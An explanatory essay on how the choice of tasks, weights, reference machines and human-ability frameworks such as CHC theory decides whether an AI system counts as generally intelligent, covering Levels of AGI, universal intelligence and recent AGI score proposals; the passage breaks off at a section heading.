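# Choosing the tasks that decide whether an AI system counts as general

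## Why a claim of generality needs a list of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, and do them about as well. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or checking spelling. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term AGI, in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg with coining it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Many definitions have appeared since. OpenAI's charter uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Legg had in mind a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Both definitions depend on a set of tasks that they don't list.

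Omitting the list of tasks matters because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. Whether a system counts as general can depend entirely on which tasks someone chose to include.

### The Levels of AGI scale

The best-known attempt to make generality measurable is *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It grades systems on two dimensions. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task, and it has six levels. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and it is graded only as narrow or general.

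| Level | Threshold | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) |
| 4, Exceptional (earlier name: Virtuoso) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) |
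| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) |

From level 2 upward, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill. Its written English, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, which is a harder test than comparison with all adults. To earn a level as a general system, a system must reach that level's threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI is therefore at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think this level comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. They place the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, but call the placement approximate and say that an unambiguous one would need a standard benchmark.

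The scale rests on six principles, four of which affect the choice of tasks. "Capabilities, not processes" means that tasks test what a system can do, not whether it understands or is conscious. "Potential, not deployment" means that a system only has to succeed in a test, since law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use. A third principle requires only cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't required. The fourth is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should match tasks people encounter and value in real life, including those with social or artistic value. Following this principle may mean giving up measures used mainly because a computer can score them.

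The last two principles conflict, because much of what people value is physical. The paper discusses a test from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in which a system must work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The test is about as true to life as a test can be, but it requires a robot body. The principles therefore narrow the choice of tasks without settling it.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the generality criterion, what share of them a system must master and whether some are compulsory. They "do not propose a benchmark", because the job is immensely complex and needs many organisations and disciplines. They call instead for a "living benchmark". Nobody can list everything that a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so the benchmark should include a procedure for generating new tasks and agreeing on them. Testers could refute a claim of generality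 by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passed the majority of the benchmark, including newly added tasks, would have the level "for practical purposes".

A living benchmark is a sensible way to keep a list of tasks from going out of date. But it replaces the question of which tasks to include with the question of who may add them, and the paper has no procedure for deciding either. The paper also doesn't settle on a pass mark. It uses "most tasks" in one place, "the majority" in another, and a very high percentage that is probably short of 100% in a third. A system that passed 60% of the benchmark would meet the first two standards and fail the third.

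Google DeepMind's later work still doesn't settle which tasks a general system must do. Morris and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, still without a task list. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues went further. They name ten mental faculties to test, ask for secret test items and for human scores on the same items, and judge existing benchmarks insufficient, but they call their scheme a starting point. The post introducing it, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), also announced a hackathon on the competition site Kaggle to get the tests built. A few months later, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still used the Competent level as their working definition of AGI in *From AGI to ASI*. They ask "But on what tasks?" about superintelligence but leave the detailed discussion out of scope, and use a theoretical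 average over all computable tasks to give their terms some grounding.

### Universe, distribution, battery, level

The *task universe* is the set of all tasks that a claim of generality covers, such as all the paid work that people do at a computer. The *task distribution* is the weight given to each task in the universe. The *task battery* is the finite sample of tasks on which testers run the system. A *level* is a named step on a scale of progress toward AGI, such as "Emerging" or "Competent".

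A claim of generality is about a whole universe of tasks, but the evidence for it comes from the battery of tasks actually tested. A battery can misrepresent its universe by leaving out whole kinds of task or by including them in the wrong proportions. Neither fault would change the score of a system that had the same success rate on every task. Current systems, however, have a *jagged profile*, meaning that they are far above people on some tasks and far below them on others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as expert on many challenging tasks while failing at some that most people find simple. These gaps can be hard to spot in advance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic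 tasks and degraded it on others that appeared similar. A designer who drops a task because a similar one seems to cover it therefore risks misjudging the system.

### Generality as an indexed claim

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the dependence into notation. The bare statement "A is an AGI" gives way to

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system and the four symbols after the bar are the things a claim has to specify. T is the task family, the universe in the terms above. Each task in it consists of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens there. The distribution μ gives each task its probability. Π measures how well A does on a task, normally as an expected score between 0 and 1. B is the resource budget: computation, memory, practice samples, time and calls to outside tools. The generality score is then

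G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with the task τ drawn from μ.

The formula gives the system's average score over many tasks drawn at random according to the weights, when it attempts each one within the budget. With a handful of task types, this is an ordinary weighted average.

In this framework, a high average isn't enough for a system to count as AGI. Majumdar sets nine axioms, including breadth (competence on a large share of the tasks drawn from μ), transfer from earlier tasks to new ones, robustness to small changes in a task, and calibrated confidence. These also refer to a distribution of tasks or goals, so whether a system counts as AGI still depends on that distribution.

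"General" is undefined without the indices. If a system does well on one task and badly on another, its score is high when all the weight is on the first task and low when it is all on the second. With any pass mark in between, the system passes under one weighting and fails under the other, so a sentence that omits the weights has no settled truth value. Majumdar's proof for the full label is looser than it should be, because choosing a convenient pass mark secures the breadth axiom but does not guarantee transfer, for example. The proof is easy to repair by starting from any system that satisfies all nine axioms under some weighting but still fails at least one task in the family, then moving enough weight onto that task to break the breadth axiom.

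Weighting all tasks equally still requires a list of tasks to weight. Equal weights across every possible problem are useless for comparing systems, because all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions, according to the "no free lunch" results of learning theory that Majumdar cites. Requiring a system to pass under every possible weighting also requires a list. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average over all weightings equals its score on its worst task. To count as general under any weights, a system would therefore have to be good at everything on the list, which no human being is.

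Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard arrived at almost the same formula in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), a couple of months before Majumdar, but they distrust it. They warn that a simple average changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks, and that it gives the same score to a system that fails only on trivial tasks and one that fails only on the hardest. They propose sorting tasks by difficulty and looking at how success declines as difficulty rises, which is more informative than a mean. They also present the result as stable when the distribution shifts. That seems too hopeful, because at each level of difficulty their curve still averages over tasks drawn from the chosen distribution, and somebody has to decide what counts as difficult.

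### One system, two verdicts

Imagine a system that succeeds on 90% of short desk tasks, 20% of multi-day projects and 5% of physical tasks. Suppose that it counts as general if its weighted success rate is at least 50%. (This is a share of tasks completed and has nothing to do with the 50th percentile of people in the Levels scale.)

If desk tasks get 80% of the weight, projects 20% and physical work none, the system scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% and counts as general. If the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, it scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 43.5% and doesn't count as general. Both sets of weights are reasonable, since the first might suit a firm buying an office assistant and the second might suit somebody asking about work in general.

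This system passes if desk tasks carry more than about 53% of the weight and fails if they carry less than about 43%, regardless of how the rest is split between the other two kinds of task. That split affects the verdict only when the weight on desk tasks is between those two figures. A claim of generality can therefore be definite without fixing every weight. Under Majumdar's framework, a claim can also name a clearly limited class of distributions.

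Changing any of the other three indices can also reverse the verdict, without retraining the system. Each example here starts from the 40/30/30 weights, under which the system failed. Removing physical tasks from the universe, as the Levels scale does, and rescaling the remaining weights raises the score to 60%. If the performance measure instead gives half credit for half-finished projects, and half of all projects end that way, the project score rises from 20% to 45% and the total to 51%. If a larger budget of time and computation lifted success on projects to 60%, the total would be 55.5%.

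Averaging across families of tasks is optional. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) defines a battery as a collection of tasks with a sampling distribution and a scoring rule. To reach a level, a system must clear a threshold in every family of tasks, judged by its worst result among the batteries that test that family. If the families are desk tasks, projects and physical tasks, each with a threshold of 50%, the imaginary system fails however the families are weighted. The verdict now depends on which families are listed, and the system passes comfortably if projects and physical tasks are left out.

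### What relativity leaves standing

Some choices of tasks are better than others. The rate of inflation depends on a basket of goods, and economists can still say that a basket of luxuries is a bad one for tracking the cost of living. Likewise, whether a set of tasks is a good one depends on what the claim of generality is used for. If it is used to forecast employment, a set whose weights are unrelated to the work people do is poor, however neat its scoring. Some comparisons don't need weights. If one system does at least as well as another on every task under consideration, its average is at least as high whatever the weights.

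Majumdar accepts that empirical advances remain meaningful, but calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error unless they specify the distribution. That is probably too harsh on how people actually talk. Most forecasters have some rough range of tasks in mind, such as office work or scientific research, and a forecast tied to a published battery of tests with a stated pass mark is well formed. The fairer complaint is that forecasts without a list of tasks are vague, so two people can disagree about a date only because they have different tasks in mind.

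Anyone writing that list must first decide where the tasks come from. They might be all computable environments, weighted by simplicity; tests of the mental abilities that psychologists distinguish in people; puzzles unlike anything the system has met; or samples of paid work. The designer must then choose whether the unit is a whole job or a single task within it. They must also decide whether to include projects that last days or weeks, whether to include physical work, and how much weight to give rare tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They then need a rule for turning the scores into a level. Finally, they must decide how much a high score still counts once developers know what the tasks are and start training for them.

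## Weighting every computable environment by its simplicity

One way to avoid picking tasks is to include all of them and let a formula set the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried this in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then interpreted "a wide range" as every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody has to choose between tasks such as chess and cooking, because the definition includes both, along with infinitely many tasks that no person has ever wanted to do.

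### How the score works

An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, earning 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The test uses rewards, as animal experiments use food, because it is meant for any system and can't assume that the system understands instructions.

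An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Υ(π) (upsilon) is the *universal intelligence* of the agent π. The set E contains all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in a single environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. (In Majumdar's notation, μ was the whole distribution of tasks.) The definition caps total reward because the usual alternative, discounting future rewards at a fixed rate, would have added a parameter that somebody had to choose.

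The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a *reference machine* (an idealised computer that can run any program). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print them. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's gets 1/2^10, or 1/1024, of the weight.

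There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity, and the weights have to shrink somehow. Legg and Hutter shrink them as complexity increases because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments weigh more, agents that bet on simple patterns do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

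The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does superbly in one environment of modest weight and fails nearly everywhere else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Adding memory or planning to the crude learner raises its score further. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the maximum score by construction. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can run AIXI or compute Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave the test for later. They don't know how people would score, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might outscore us, since much of the human brain is specialised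 for human senses.

### A change of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter rely on a standard result, the invariance theorem, to limit this dependence. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so the complexity of an environment on two machines differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. A difference of 20 bits is negligible when compressing a large file, but the formula for Υ uses complexity as a negative exponent of 2, so the same difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

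If the shortest program for environment A is 30 bits long and the shortest for environment B is 40 bits, A weighs 1024 times as much as B. On a second machine that has much of B built in, B might need only 20 bits while A still needs 30. B's weight is then 2^20 (about a million) times what it was, and B weighs 1024 times as much as A. Across these two environments, an agent that excels only at A scores higher than one that excels only at B under the first machine's weights, but lower under the second's.

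Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings can change in this way, though they expected the effect to be minor for capable systems and simple machines. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) showed how large it can get. For any chosen environment, it is possible to build a machine that generates that environment from the one-bit program "1" and accepts ordinary programs only if 21 zeros come first. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than a millionth. If that environment is chess, Υ is just chess skill divided by two. If Deep Blue collects 0.9 of the reward on offer at chess and the table-keeping learner collects 0.1, their scores are about 0.45 and 0.05, so Deep Blue, the textbook example of a narrow system, ranks as the more intelligent of the two.

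*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the general result, which undermines Hutter's own measure. AIXI also contains a reference machine, since it uses the same kind of weights for its beliefs about which environment it is in. It gets the top score only if the tester uses the same machine, and the proofs exploit this by changing either AIXI's machine or the tester's.

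AIXI can score badly if its machine is changed while the tester's stays the same. For any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects more than a tiny reward from the policy, it follows the policy and never discovers that this belief is false. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

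The other proof keeps AIXI fixed and changes the tester's machine. The new machine puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. A similar choice of machine can bring any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

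Dropping the weights doesn't help either. Without them, one system could still outrank another by matching it on every task and beating it on some, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do this when the tasks include every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently, each has an environment that rewards it and punishes the other at the point where they first differ. The ranking therefore depends more on the weights as the set of tasks grows.

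The theorems use these contrived machines to show that the formula allows silly rankings, but they don't show that an ordinary machine would produce them.

### Simple environments decide most of the score

Even with a sensible machine, the weights may fall too fast as complexity rises. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that the 16 or so environments of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the more complex and interesting ones. An agent that solved every environment up to 20 bits and none beyond would get nearly full marks, but they doubt it would be more intelligent than one that does reasonably well across all environments.

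Long programs don't guarantee hard environments, either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions that is trivial unless the agent happens to make one particular sequence of moves. However complex the full environment is, an agent that misses the sequence encounters only the simple part. If the sequence is 20 moves long, an agent acting at random finds the difficult part about once in a million attempts.

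Hibbard thinks Occam's razor may be misapplied here. A shorter program is a better answer to a question, such as what comes next in a series. In Υ the programs are the questions, and longer ones are harder, so arguably they should get more weight. But he recognizes that they can't, because infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, so the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. On any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score.

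### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious reply is to pick a natural machine, but "natural" is hard to define. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's size, measured by its internal states and symbols. In 2010, Markus Müller tried giving more weight to machines that other machines can simulate with short programs, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine.

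Their figures suggest that it is also a weak filter. The machine that makes AIXI follow a policy as long as its expected reward stays above 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to run that one grows with the complexity of the policy, but "do nothing" is a very short policy. The filter would therefore exclude machines with elaborate biases but admit some with crude ones.

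Recent work hasn't solved the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to several agents in one world, acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) assigns a weight to every machine instead of picking one, but the resulting class of predictors is equivalent to the ordinary one, and somebody still has to choose the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because it stands out. Agreement would make scores comparable, but it would give no reason to think that the environments favoured by that machine are the ones that matter.

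The choice of machine is less of a problem for prediction than for action. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a predictor trained with one machine's weights keeps the same form of average-case guarantee under another's, with constants that depend only on the two machines. These constants can be enormous. If program lengths on the two machines differ by up to 20 bits, the bound multiplies the predictor's training error by 4^20, which is about a trillion. Still, a predictor sees the right answer after each guess, so evidence can gradually correct a bad starting assumption, whereas an agent learns nothing about the results of actions it never tries.

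### Fitting the weights to the world

Hibbard's second result shows why some bias in the weights is necessary. He considers environments with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1. This happens because for each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, another gives 0 and is otherwise identical. Since the state never recurs, an agent can't learn from experience which of the two environments it is in. Hibbard argues that the physical universe never returns to an earlier state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

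This is a version, for agents, of the "no free lunch" results that Majumdar cites against equal weights. Critics had used those results to argue that universal intelligence is impossible, and Legg and Hutter answered that their own weights are not uniform. They are right, but weights are useful only if they favor environments where the past helps predict the future, so any useful set of weights assumes something about what the world is like.

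Hibbard proposes to make the assumption explicit by generating environments from an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. His reasons are that numbers describe much of the physical world and that people predict it by noticing similarities. His longer version adds a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few trivial environments from dominating. The maximum makes the set finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer, and harder environments can count for more than easier ones.

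Ben Goertzel's "pragmatic" measure of 2010 takes the distribution of environments and goals as an input, which a tester could fit to the everyday world. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued in 2011 that, on many reference machines, a randomly drawn environment almost never contains another agent, so a test using the universal weights barely measures social behaviour. They proposed distributions modelled on evolution instead. Both proposals make the measure more relevant to people, but somebody has to choose which everyday world or evolutionary history the test should resemble.

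### From formula to test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. They avoid calculating complexities by drawing programs at random. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular 30-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−30), so shorter programs appear more often without explicit weighting. This method counts every program that generates an environment, not only the shortest. An agent's average reward over the sample estimates its score, and they call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

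Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape and change the numbers on it. They added an instruction for random numbers, cut off programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and threw out those that didn't both read input and write output. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of the rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

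They tested six agents. One acted at random, one tracked the average reward for each action, three used variants of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation), and the last was MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation to AIXI. In runs of 100,000 turns the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learns slowly, so the ranking depended on the number of turns as well as the weights. Changing the number of tape symbols, the order of reward and observation, or the computation limit made no qualitative difference.

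Legg and Veness find this encouraging because BF was the first and only machine they tried, though they admit that it is one data point. It is rather weak evidence, because all their variations are tweaks to the same language and several of the agents are refinements of one another, so most reasonable tests would rank them in that order. The choice of weights matters when systems have different strengths, which this experiment hardly tests.

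A sample of 200,000 usable random programs weakens the complaint about simple environments. Just under 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, and a good share had 20 or more. By 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. How much the simplest environments dominate therefore also depends on the machine and on which programs the tester discards. Legg and Veness also report trials by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than basic Q-learning in small, randomly wired environments. They suspect that random structure suits algorithms better than it suits people, which is plausible. This would mean that a test can be free of human bias and still miss most of what people are good at.

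Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed a different usable test, an "anytime" test meant for any animal or artificial system, whatever its speed or ability. The examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the examinee's level so that a capable system doesn't waste time on easy tasks. It replaces K with a computable relative, Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. It uses only environments that distinguish between agents, react immediately and have balanced expected rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments, but Leike and Hutter's theorems leave it unclear what an unbiased machine would be.

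The newest repair drops the search for a neutral machine. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses language models as reference machines. A program is now a prompt in plain English, and its length in bits is a measure of how improbable the model finds it. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program on such a machine, even though the list has no mathematical pattern. The test asks for the next terms of a sequence, and accepts a sequence only if no rival rule of similar length continues it differently. (The ARC puzzles of François Chollet also grew out of this theory, but Hernández-Orallo points out that it plays no working part in them.)

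With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the machine, 51 of 151 generated sequences passed all the filters. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, whose success fell as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. He then repeated the exercise with two other small models as machines. The Kt at which a model reached two-thirds accuracy varied a lot between machines. For GPT-5.6-sol, it was 129 bits on Qwen3-14B and 194 on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The models' ranking on this measure changed much less. GPT-5.6-sol came first on both Qwen machines and third on Phi-4, and the same six models filled the top six places every time. The sets of sequences also differed, so small differences between machines mean little.

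This is better evidence for the "natural machine" reply than anything in the older papers, because it tests systems people argue about. But it covers only sequences, and the three machines learned from much the same kind of text. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias toward English and Western culture, and says he has only partly dealt with the dependence on the machine.

### A machine is a set of weights

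Legg and Hutter's measure remains useful as a limiting case. It defines performance over everything computable exactly, and it shows that generality can't mean doing equally well everywhere. Genewein and colleagues, whose group includes Legg and Hutter, ground their terms in the measure but say they don't mean it literally. They allow restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest" if all computable tasks seem too many, though a strict limit would void many of AIXI's guarantees. They also grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources to train on, which requires someone to decide which sources are interesting.

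They caution that the score applies to a model's architecture together with its training procedure, because AIXI is a method of learning. Claims of generality are usually about the finished chatbot, which should be compared with a version of AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

For practical work, people tend to go back to a list of tasks. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, starts from Υ, notes that it is uncomputable, and substitutes an ordinary weighted average over a finite set of tasks. One advantage of a list is that anyone can see what it leaves out, such as cooking, while very few people could work out what a reference machine favours.

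## Building the battery from human mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing people's mental abilities and sorting them into kinds. Someone who needs a list of tasks for AGI can borrow from this work, since humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study. The tasks then cover whatever a capable human mind can do, grouped by mental ability instead of by job.

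### How psychologists arrived at the list

The list that AI researchers borrow most often comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence. Its authors relied on *factor analysis*, a statistical method that explains the correlations between many tests by a few hidden variables, or factors. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but less reliably on a test of rotating shapes in the mind. The two vocabulary tests probably draw on something that the shapes test mostly doesn't. With all scores on a standard scale, the model treats a person's score on a test as

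score = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + remainder

Each f is the person's standing on one factor. Each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and the remainder is specific to the test. If two tests share a single factor and have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on it, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst looks for a small set of factors whose loadings give correlations close to those in the data.

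In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 datasets. He found three layers: over 70 narrow abilities, eight broad ones such as fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), and one general factor at the top. Raymond Cattell and John Horn also had a list of broad abilities but rejected the general factor. Kevin McGrew combined the two models in 1997, according to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* traces the merger to contacts between Carroll, Horn and the developers of the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests, who wanted to bring test design closer to research.

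Researchers are still revising the list of abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Researchers classified learning and retrieval as one broad ability until new evidence led them to separate the two. *Giftedness* describes an update with 16 broad abilities.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

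*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), co-written by McGrew, turns CHC theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. It divides those skills into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total "AGI Score" of 100% means AGI. Each ability's 10 points are split among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what others believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules.

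Hendrycks and colleagues wrote task specifications with examples instead of a fixed dataset. A grader picks the best tests available at the time and decides whether the system can do what the specification describes. Passing a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient to meet the specification. The battery should therefore stay useful for longer than a fixed set of questions, which developers can train on. But two graders may give the same system different scores, and readers then have to decide whose judgment is reasonable.

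The paper has full profiles of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability has a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
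| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

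A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model could retain much from one session to the next. Both models also scored zero out of 4 on avoiding invented facts, which is part of the retrieval score. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, although newer ones have long since replaced both.

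The well-educated adult is a hypothetical standard. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested skill, which takes more than a degree. Almost no one could do some of the tasks unaided, such as generating images and short videos, which is worth 3 points under visual processing.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* credits the definition for taking its structure from earlier theory, so that nobody can narrow it after seeing a system's results. It also notes that the theory didn't settle how to adapt or weight the tests, and these choices can change the score substantially. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one ability, the resulting eight abilities would match the shorter CHC list, and GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%. If storage and retrieval were instead treated as one ability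 again and speed were dropped, the score would rise to 65%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the equal weighting a flat checklist and asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can be generally intelligent, however high its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that a plain average can hide such a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point. They describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage as having a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the ability profile along with the overall score.

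### Ten faculties and a human baseline

Google DeepMind's framework has no total score. Burnell and colleagues drew its ten faculties from psychological testing, experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

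Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks that isolate particular abilities and vary in difficulty and format. These should be *held-out tasks*, which developers never see, and an independent party should audit them. Testers then measure a *human baseline*, which is how well a stated group of people performs on the same tasks under the same conditions. Here the group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Finally, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty and report the ten results as a profile, with their uncertainty.

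This standard is better defined than that of a hypothetical well-educated adult, but harder to meet than it looks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one adult in eleven would be. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at all ten medians would match or beat only one adult in eleven on all ten faculties at once.

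The two lists differ most in the following areas.

| Area | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | one of the ten abilities | outside the ten, but measured for all of them |
| Attention | no ability of its own | a faculty |
| Metacognition | no ability of its own; avoiding invented facts (4 points) comes closest | a faculty, including calibrated confidence and noticing errors |
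| Social cognition | theory of mind (2 points), plus parts of knowledge and vision | a faculty, including cooperation, negotiation and persuasion |
| Motor output | left out, except for moving a mouse pointer (1 point) | part of generation, including control of a body or robot |
| Learning | mostly under memory storage | a faculty separate from memory |

Some of these differences come from the underlying psychology. *How do we measure attention?* explains that CHC theory has no broad ability for attention and treats it as a property of reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want to measure it because some tasks require speed, such as noticing hazards in time when driving a car.

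Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with imaginary systems. Their list is broader than the older one in attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition, but it is hardest to apply in these areas because good tests of them are scarce.

### Whether human factors fit machines

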